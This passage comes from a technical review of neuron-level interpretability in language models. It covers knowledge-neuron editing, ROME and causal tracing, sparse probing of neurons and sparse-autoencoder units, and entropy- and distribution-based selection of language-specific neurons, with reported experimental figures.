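Erasing inconsistent facts worked about as well as erasing other facts under the original phrasing, but largely failed under other phrasings. If the neurons found for one phrasing had held the fact, erasure should have worked under the other phrasings too. The two larger models also have low scores in the "same phrasing" column, which suggests that much of what produces the answer lies outside the neurons the search finds.

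One could try to remove the fact by zeroing the neurons for every phrasing at once. In LLaMA3-8b, this raised the score on other phrasings from 0.04 to 0.40 for inconsistent facts, but it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 105 percent, compared with 18 percent for consistent facts. The score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on only five random entries at a time, so the exact figures may be noisy, but perplexity rose even more in the other two models, by 150 and 202 percent. Removing one fact should not do this much damage if a few neurons store only that fact.

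Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that the attention layers select which neurons become active for a given wording. They call this "query localization". An editing method that favours neurons with consistent roles across phrasings improved erasure in LLaMA3-8b by 8 and 9 percent over two baselines. This modest gain supports their account less than the failed erasures do.

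There is also a more basic reason to expect many neurons to share the work of recalling facts. To recall which sport an athlete plays, a model has to combine a first name with a surname. It should link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without linking a "Michael Duncan" to it. A single neuron could do this for one athlete:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(m+j-1)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The activation is 1 only when both names are present. Such a neuron would be a knowledge neuron in the strictest sense, but a model that used one for every person it stores facts about would need an enormous number of neurons. A model can use fewer if each neuron helps to look up many people and each person depends on many neurons.

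Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to reverse-engineer this kind of lookup at the level of neurons and considered several ways neurons might share it, but they did not fully explain it. On its own, this is weak evidence that facts are distributed, since the right tools might have found a simple mechanism. Still, a determined search found no obvious set of neurons for even a narrow type of fact that a person can state in one word.

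In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give the apparent spread of facts over many neurons as one of three reasons why researchers gave up on neurons, citing *Fact Finding* and *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai et al., 2024). Their own experiments partly confirm this spread, since they usually had to change many of the neurons involved in recalling a fact before the model got the fact wrong.

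However, Shone and Dunlap also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output, and concluded that models recall facts through several interpretable paths. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons that researchers can still understand. For example, if several neurons contribute "Ireland", "capital city" and "Dublin" in different ways, removing one may do little harm, but a researcher can still see what each one does.

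One of their examples also shows why a neuron that helps to produce an answer may not store the fact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. It does this through its negative pole, by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". A researcher who studied only the Gospel question might well have called it a knowledge neuron for the Gospel's authorship, but it is more accurate to say that it promotes a name that both facts include.

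Among recent work, the results of Arora and colleagues support the original thesis most strongly. They found small sets of neurons that encode steps of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changes the model's answer. This is good evidence that a small group of neurons can have a specific and important role. But the step from city to state applies to many cities, so these neurons fit the idea of a shared mechanism better than that of a separate store for each fact.

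Developers can apparently train a model to confine knowledge to certain parts of it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a project from December 2025 that localised dangerous knowledge in a subset of a model's parameters so that developers could remove it after training. Another, from July 2026, placed knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses in modules that developers can switch on or off. These projects change how the model learns, whereas researchers who look for knowledge neurons assume that ordinary training has already confined each fact to a few units. The evidence from LLaMA3-8b makes that look unlikely for most facts.

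### Whether editing the neurons edits the knowledge

An edit must first change the model's answer. The original edits to BERT produced the intended answer in about a third of cases. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which Yao and colleagues applied knowledge-neuron editing to two larger models and two collections of facts. The success rate of these edits ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 percent.

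Other methods change answers much more reliably. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Instead of picking out a few neurons, it changes the output vectors of a whole MLP layer:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+c_i\,u$$

The vector $u$ is the same for every neuron, and the number $c_i$ sets how much of it neuron $i$ receives. ROME computes both so that, when the model processes the subject's name, the layer's output leads to the new answer. In tests by Niu and colleagues, ROME produced the new answer in 96 to 100 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B.

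Niu and colleagues also tested whether the edited models behaved as if they had learned a new fact. The symmetry test reverses the relation, so a model whose answer for the capital of Canada changes from Ottawa to Rome should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". GPT-2 XL still completed it with "Italy", and still gave Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". The synonymy test replaces a word with an equivalent one. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia".

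Niu and colleagues also built larger tests of symmetry and synonymy from ParaRel. For symmetry, they used facts about capitals. For synonymy, they changed a person's field of work in the model and then asked for the person's occupation. For example, a model that now places the philosopher Anaxagoras in linguistics should call him a linguist. They report that success was much lower on both tests than on the edited prompt.

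The example about Rome is a harsh test, because "Rome is the capital of Italy" remains true and competes with the new answer. The same problem affects any edit that assigns one country's capital to another. The failure on "tooth pain" is harder to excuse, since nothing in the edit distinguishes it from a toothache. An edit to grammar failed in a similar way. When Niu and colleagues made the model write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers", the change affected other sentences about the authors but left sentences about "the pilots" correct.

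Yao and colleagues had already found a related weakness, which Niu and colleagues describe. If an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city where he studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded on about 90 percent of simple paraphrases, but on only about 50 percent of questions about such consequences.

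ROME edits a layer rather than a chosen set of neurons, so its failures on symmetry and synonymy are only indirect evidence about editing knowledge neurons. But they show that a changed answer is not enough to establish that an edit has changed the model's knowledge, since ROME's edits almost always change the answer and can still fail to change what should follow from it.

It is also not enough to show where the knowledge was. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the place where a fact seems to be. Their study concerns whole MLP layers and not single neurons. They located facts by causal tracing, the method that motivated ROME's choice of layers. It has three steps:

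1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, which makes the correct answer very unlikely. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token position. The more this raises the probability of the correct answer, the more information about the fact those layers appear to carry.

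Hase and colleagues applied this to 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they also used ROME to insert a false answer separately at each of nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

If editing works best where a fact is stored, layers with strong tracing effects should be easier to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

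ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects how much worse the last layer did. The high success rates are also a problem for using editing to confirm where a fact is, because an edit that works at almost any layer cannot show that the fact was in the one the researcher chose.

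The model's structure makes this less surprising. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at any of many layers can push strongly enough towards the new answer to outweigh what the other layers contribute. The old information may still be in the model. Hase and colleagues note that the original work on knowledge neurons also used interventions to check its results, and that such checks do not show whether intervening elsewhere in the network could produce the same change.

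Hase and colleagues tried four other versions of the editing task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped predict success mainly in the version designed to match tracing most closely, where the model had to recover the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. They concluded that understanding a model's mechanisms may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree. They think the methods fail because they look only at MLP layers, and that a fuller understanding that included attention would allow better edits.

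More recent work on other methods also suggests that a model's answers can change without its knowledge changing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. *Believe It or Not* (October 2025) tested how deeply models believe implanted facts. According to the summary on Anthropic's blog, training a model on synthetic documents sometimes implants a genuine belief, but not always. This training does not require finding the neurons for a fact first.

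### Which of the three claims hold

The claim that some neurons affect the expression of a fact is well supported. Researchers using different methods have found such neurons in several models, and changing them has much larger effects than changing random neurons. These neurons often affect many facts that share an answer or a type of answer, and a handful of them seldom determines the model's output.

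The claim that a few neurons hold a fact is probably false for most facts in models such as LLaMA3-8b. It may be roughly right for a minority of facts that keep some of the same neurons across phrasings, although even these keep only a few.

The claim that editing these neurons edits the knowledge has the least support. Neuron edits often fail to change the answer they target, and more powerful edits to whole layers change answers without reliably changing the other answers they imply. Testing neuron edits directly for symmetry and synonymy would make the evidence more complete, but there is little reason to expect them to do better than the layer edits.

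## Sparse probing for features in one or a few neurons

Sparse probing starts with a property of the text, such as being in French, and searches for a small group of neurons whose activations reveal it, whereas attribution methods search for neurons that made a given answer more probable. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing to search for more than 100 features in seven language models. Some features seemed to have a dedicated neuron, while others depended on several neurons that also responded to unrelated things.

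### How a k-sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success only shows that the information is somewhere in that layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons. To build one for French, a researcher would:

1. Collect passages in several languages and label each as French or not.
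2. Run the model on them and record the activation of every neuron in one MLP layer, averaged over each passage because the label applies to the passage as a whole.
3. Choose the $k$ neurons that best separate the two groups.
4. Train a linear classifier on those $k$ activations alone, and test it on new passages.

Repeating the last two steps for different values of $k$ gives a curve of accuracy against $k$. Gurnee and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true positives that it finds):

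$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test set has 100 examples with a feature and 900 without it. If one neuron fires on 98 of the 100 and on 2 of the 900, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.98. If no other neuron adds information, the curve is flat from $k=1$.

Now suppose that several neurons fire on all 100 examples, but each also fires on a random third of the other 900. A probe that uses one of these neurons has 300 false alarms. A probe that requires two of them to fire has about 100, and each additional neuron removes about two thirds of the false alarms that remain.

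| Neurons used ($k$) | F1 with one dedicated neuron | F1 with overlapping neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The difficult step is choosing the neurons, because a layer of 2,048 has about two million possible pairs and more than $10^{21}$ possible groups of eight. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the feature, and take the top $k$. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including an optimisation algorithm that can prove its choice is the best, given enough time. The methods performed similarly. With one neuron, ranking and optimisation both averaged an F1 score of 0.83 in the best layer for each feature. With eight, they averaged 0.89 and 0.90 respectively, but ranking took 0.3 seconds and optimisation took 53 seconds.

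Eight random neurons averaged a score of 0.76, so a score of 0.8 with eight neurons would be weak evidence that those neurons have anything special to do with the feature.

The seven models, all from EleutherAI's Pythia family, range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. The features fell into ten categories, including the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting, two-word compounds, and facts about people such as their occupation.

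### Word combinations in early layers

The phrase "social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is quite different from that of either word alone, so a model needs some way to recognise the combination. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that do this for each of 21 such compounds. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short sequences ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by something else.

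Many single neurons separated the compound from the alternatives almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word combinations. One, in the second layer of the smallest model, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words starting with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 passages would have described the neuron quite wrongly.

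A flat curve is therefore not enough to show that a neuron is dedicated to a feature. The negative examples all contained one of the compound's two words, so the probe could not show what else the neurons responded to.

Three neurons in the same layer each fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire when only one of the words was present. Each also fired on other things, sometimes more strongly. But those other things differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs can never be active at once and interfere in the sum.

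Gurnee and colleagues called this the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. It shows several mixed neurons jointly identifying one phrase, but the claim that the model represents more features than it has neurons is an inference from the very large number of phrases and names that models recognise. Researchers still dispute how much superposition current models have.

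Two further checks support their account. In early layers, the 50 best neurons predicted a compound better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, as expected if the neuron axes matter. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In a simplified mathematical model, this pattern helps suppress interference between overlapping features, though the researchers acknowledge it could have other causes.

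### Context neurons in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected features that describe a whole passage to be more likely to have dedicated neurons. Knowing that a text is in French helps a model predict nearly every token in it, so interference from other features would worsen many predictions. The probes found such neurons, mostly in middle layers, for natural languages, programming languages and types of document such as US patents.

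Because these probes used activations averaged over a passage, they could not distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. The researchers therefore also recorded the activations token by token. One neuron in the seventh layer of the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. This suggests that one function of context neurons is to help the model interpret ambiguous tokens.

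To test whether the model used its French neuron, researchers set the neuron's activation to zero on every token and measured the change in loss, a standard measure of prediction error. In the 70-million-parameter model, loss on French text rose by 8 percent on average, while loss on other text barely changed. If the neuron mattered only because it supplied a constant that later layers need, removing it would probably have harmed other languages too, so this is good evidence that the neuron has a specific role in processing French.

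In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised loss by only 0.2 percent. A model with over 40 times as many neurons probably has other ways to detect the language. Later studies often select groups of language neurons, usually by how frequently they fire on each language.

Gurnee and colleagues thought these neurons were probably monosemantic but stressed that this is very hard to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons did not fire on comments in code. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that it never appears in a sample.

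### How model size changes the picture

For each kind of feature, the researchers varied $k$ from 256 down to 1 and compared the models. On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons. This trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. Some of the simplest text features, such as capitalisation, needed fewer neurons in the smallest models.

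"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" proposes two explanations for why the number of neurons needed to detect a feature changes with model size. A larger model can learn rarer features, so some features get their own neuron only in larger models. A larger model can also split a broad feature into finer ones. In a hypothetical example, a small model might use one neuron for any word in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the large model, even though each neuron had become more specific. These explanations are less secure than the findings about individual neurons, because the example of splitting is hypothetical and all the models came from one family trained on the same data.

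### What a probe can miss

A successful probe shows only that a neuron's activation correlates with a feature. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted people's gender, occupation and whether they were alive. Ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about the same facts. The model may have computed the fact earlier, or other neurons may have compensated.

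The result also depends on the dataset. If the negative examples in a dataset for politicians are all other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will score well. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of text to affect the score.

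A rising curve is ambiguous too. Suppose the feature is being an athlete, the 100 positive examples are split equally among five sports, and the model has one perfect neuron for each sport. A probe with one neuron finds only 20 of the athletes and scores 0.33. With two, three and four neurons it scores 0.57, 0.75 and 0.89. This curve looks much like the one for overlapping neurons in the table, although each neuron here has a single clear meaning.

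Separating the F1 score into precision and recall helps distinguish the sport neurons from the overlapping neurons. The sport neurons have high precision and low recall, while the overlapping neurons, like all the compound-word neurons in the study, have high recall and low precision. Researchers can also check which neurons fire together, since only one sport neuron should fire for each athlete. That check fails when a feature is a combination of others, because neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football" would all fire together on a living female footballer, just as neurons in superposition would.

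A probe limited to a few neurons will leave out any neuron that duplicates one it already uses. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) show in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that this problem can be serious. They trained sparse probes on Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons, to distinguish questions the model answered correctly ten times out of ten from questions it always got wrong. The probes used each neuron's contribution to its layer's output.

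With eight neurons, the probe for biomedical questions had an AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 chosen neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe left out, and refitting the probe on resampled data often selected different neurons. Suppressing nine chosen neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. The chosen neurons are useful predictors, but probably a somewhat arbitrary sample from a larger group.

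### How a German neuron forms in training

The Pythia models come with checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during training. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) used these in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* to track neurons that respond to German in the 70-million-parameter model. At each checkpoint, they trained a $k=1$ probe on every neuron to distinguish German from English.

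At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most did so around checkpoint 10, when the model rapidly improved at predicting text in both languages, and most had lost the ability by checkpoint 15. Ablating them usually had no noticeable effect. Since all the negative examples were in English, some of these neurons may have responded to foreign text in general.

The exception was a neuron in the fourth of the model's six layers. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Quirke and colleagues ablated it by fixing its activation at its average on English text. This raised the loss on German text 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20 and more than 10 percent by checkpoint 100. The neuron detected German accurately long before the model relied on it much, so its probe score was a poor guide to its importance.

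Quirke and colleagues separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. They measured the direct effect by ablating the neuron while holding all later layers at their normal activations. To measure the indirect effect, they let the later layers respond to the ablation but kept the neuron's own contribution to the output. Both effects were large. The neuron directly raised the probability of common German tokens, and it also enabled later neurons to recognise and complete German three-token sequences.

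The model had learned these sequences by about checkpoint 10, before it needed the German neuron to predict them. By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on them. The researchers chose sequences for which the neuron mattered, so this figure does not apply to German text in general. It is unclear why the model came to depend on the neuron, since its predictions of these sequences improved only slightly after checkpoint 10. The researchers suggest that the dependence stops the later neurons from firing by mistake on text in other languages.

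These results strengthen the case for context neurons because they show what one such neuron does, as well as when it fires. They also show how many neurons can pass a probe without having a measurable role.

### Probes on neurons, SAE units and full activations

If the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) match features better than neurons do, a probe should need fewer of them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included this test in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs. They probed more than 200 SAEs on 35 tasks, such as identifying someone's profession from a biography, using one, two or five units per probe. All the SAEs clearly beat a baseline that used the same number of residual-stream coordinates. The baseline's accuracy was 0.65 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

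But single residual-stream coordinates are a weak baseline, and comparing SAE units with them doesn't show whether SAE units do better than MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that new dictionary-learning methods should have to be compared with MLP neurons.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compares SAE units with MLP neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, without using probes. The activations of 100 random SAE units were significantly more interpretable on average than those of 100 random neurons, which typically fired in several unrelated contexts. This is evidence that the typical neuron responds to several unrelated features. It is consistent with the discovery of context neurons, because probing selects the best neuron for a feature, which need not be typical.

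Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE units give better probes than a model's full activations. They assembled 113 classification tasks and applied several kinds of probe to the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without. Including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance, and it brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare.

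SAE probes did better with 128 units than with 16, which suggests that many of these properties are spread over more than a handful of units. Gurnee and colleagues had found something similar when they probed neurons to detect false statements. Their sparse probes did badly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 percent.

The SAE experiments also confirm that a probe's score on one dataset can easily be misleading. One SAE unit distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by humans with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French.

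Newer SAEs have changed this only a little. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) introduced a design that beat earlier ones on SAEBench's probing tasks, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. The second result probably deserves more weight, because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the probing test based on those 113 tasks was the most reliable of the SAE quality measures he examined. On SAEBench's original probing test with one unit, two scores had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was likely to be real.

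An SAE may score well on probing without having learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values scored within 3 to 8 percent of fully trained ones when probes used five units. As with the eight random neurons, the score means little without a random baseline.

The best recent evidence on neurons themselves comes from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which ran k-sparse probes for 58 concepts on the MLP neurons of 12 newer models. Some were mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In these models, a probe on a single neuron often did nearly as well as a probe on a larger group. In ordinary, "dense" models, single-neuron probes did worse, and performance improved as more neurons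 were added.

The comparison somewhat favours the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also reported the best expert for each concept, which gave these models many more chances to yield a good probe. Still, the results support the claim that some features have a nearly dedicated neuron, and extend it to models with gated MLPs.

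Results from mixture-of-experts models also complicate the findings about size. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model that used 1 billion parameters per token were more specific than those in a dense model from the same family that used 7 billion. Among the mixture-of-experts models, neurons were more specific when the router used a smaller share of the experts. How a model divides its neurons may therefore matter more than how many parameters it uses.

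The finding about word combinations has had less scrutiny. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on middle layers, and Herbst and colleagues reported only the best layer for each concept, so neither study tests whether early layers rely on overlapping neurons.

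## Neurons selected for a language or a behaviour

Researchers can also select neurons by measuring how often or how strongly each one fires under several conditions, such as text in different languages, and keeping those that fire most selectively for one condition. They then suppress or amplify the whole group to see how the model's behaviour changes. This method often selects hundreds or thousands of neurons, compared with the handful that sparse probes usually select.

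A convincing result must show that the neurons respond selectively and that changing them affects the behaviour. It must also show that changing random neurons does not have the same effect, and that changing the selected ones leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

### An entropy score for languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed a widely used version of the recipe. For each neuron, they estimated the share of tokens $p_k$ in each language $k$ on which the neuron is active. They divided these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy of the result:

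$$\mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k,\qquad p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

LAPE stands for "language activation probability entropy". It is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages and highest when the neuron is equally active in all of them. These made-up neurons show how it works with four languages:

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
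| Active mainly in French | 2% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Active in every language | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| Rarely active, but mainly in French | 0.2% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| Quiet only in English | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.19 |

The rarely active neuron scores as well as the strongly French one, because dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity. Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold. They took the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those active on more than a set share of tokens in at least one language. That share was 51.5 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

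They used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. In gated models, they counted a neuron as active when its gate value, $\mathrm{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)$, was above zero, so the score does not depend on the value that the gate multiplies.

In LLaMA-2 70B, which has about 2.29 million neurons, the method selected around 23,000. Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language at a time to zero and asked the model open-ended questions in six languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. These are the ratings for four of the languages:

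| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Zeroing random neurons barely changed the ratings, so the selected neurons clearly matter. But their effect is less specific than the name "language-specific neurons" suggests. Zeroing the Spanish neurons damaged the French answers almost as much as zeroing the French neurons did, and most groups also did some harm to unrelated languages. The damage was more selective in a test of how well the smaller LLaMA-2 7B predicted text. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, which shared about a quarter of their neurons.

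LLaMA-2 often answers in English when someone writes to it in another language. Amplifying the neurons for a language to their usual level in that language increased the share of answers in the right language from 40 to 99 percent for Indonesian and from 60 to 97 percent for Vietnamese. Ratings of the answers' content rose for five languages and fell slightly for Vietnamese. However, making a model answer in a language is easier than making it more capable in that language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative result on improving capability.

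Most of the selected neurons were near the bottom and top of the model. The second layer had about 7,000 and each of the last four had over 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. The context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found by probing were mostly in middle layers, but they used different models and selection rules.

### Why zeroing English neurons did nothing

In LLaMA-2 70B, the entropy score selected only 836 neurons for English, but between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues speculated that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the training data. Later work suggests that their method missed many relevant neurons.

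*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in September, compares the whole range of a neuron's gate values instead of counting how often they are positive. If $p_k(v)$ is the distribution of those values in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

$$S(k,k')=\int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into the two groups whose distributions overlap least. It keeps the neurons with the clearest divisions and assigns each to the smaller group. A neuron that is quiet only in English can easily pass this test, even though its entropy is close to the maximum.

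The researchers then compared two ways of suppressing the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They either set the gate values to zero or replaced them with the neuron's average over the other six languages. The table gives the resulting rise in loss on text in the language concerned:

| Language | Entropy score: zero | Entropy score: other languages' average | Overlap method: zero | Overlap method: other languages' average |
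|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Setting the 188 English neurons from the overlap method to zero had almost no effect, but replacing their values with the average from other languages raised the loss by 1.466, which more than quadruples perplexity. On English text, the typical neuron in this group has an average gate value within about half a standard deviation of zero, so zero is a normal value for it. The average from the other languages is about 1.6 standard deviations away.

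The choice of neurons also matters. The 61 English neurons selected by entropy had almost no effect under either replacement, so a researcher who used the entropy score and zero ablation could easily have concluded that the model had no neurons important for English.

It is less clear that "English neurons" is the right name for the new group. Their gate values average 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages, and about 70 percent of them have a negative average on English. Since Swish never goes below about −0.28, a negative gate value means that the gate is nearly closed. Many of these neurons therefore seem to respond to non-English text, and the replacement activates them on English, where they are normally inactive. The damage shows that predicting English depends on these neurons staying inactive, unlike predicting French, which depends on neurons that fire for French.

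A steering test fits this reading. The researchers tried to switch the model's output from English to another language by changing English neurons whose gate values are normally negative on English. This worked 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 1 percent when they changed the 61 neurons selected by entropy. For switches into English, the entropy-selected neurons did better, working 97 percent of the time compared with 71 percent.

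*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes the gap between the two kinds of ablation as mainly an English phenomenon, but its Spanish results show a similar gap. Only about 2 percent of the Spanish neurons have a negative average activation on Spanish, so the same explanation can apply to only a few of them. Perhaps ablating a small minority of the neurons causes most of the damage.

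There is strong evidence that the effect is specific to the selected neurons and the target language. The replacement moves neurons far from their usual values, so the size of the change alone might have caused the damage. To check this, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by only 0.013, compared with an average of 1.198 for the selected neurons. Replacing the selected neurons raised the loss in other languages by only 0.006. On Belebele, a reading test with four answer choices, the intervention lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.94 percentage points, from an overall average of 47.0 percent, and left the other languages essentially unchanged.

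Chinese appears to be an exception in the table because the overlap method assigned 93 percent of the neurons associated with it to groups of languages, most often to Chinese and Japanese together. Replacing the values of the 232 neurons assigned to that pair raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

The gate value is also only part of a gated neuron's activation. The full activation was positive about half the time in every language, so its sign gives an entropy score very little information for telling languages apart. The researchers measured selectivity as the damage to the target languages divided by the damage to the others. When they selected neurons by the full activation instead of the gate value, selectivity fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for the entropy score, but only from 273.7 to 193.9 for the overlap method. The exact ratios may be unreliable because the damage to the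 other languages is close to zero.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Behaviours are harder to study in this way than languages, because it is less obvious which texts to compare. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucination, which means giving a plausible but false answer. They collected correct and false answers to trivia questions from six models. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the whole layer's output at the tokens of the answer:

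$$c_i=\frac{\lVert a_i v_i\rVert}{\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j\rVert}$$

This measure counts only the size of a neuron's contribution, so it treats the neuron's two poles alike. Gao and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to distinguish false answers from correct ones, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". The classifiers used at most 0.035 percent of a model's neurons, and the one for Gemma 3 4B used about 35.

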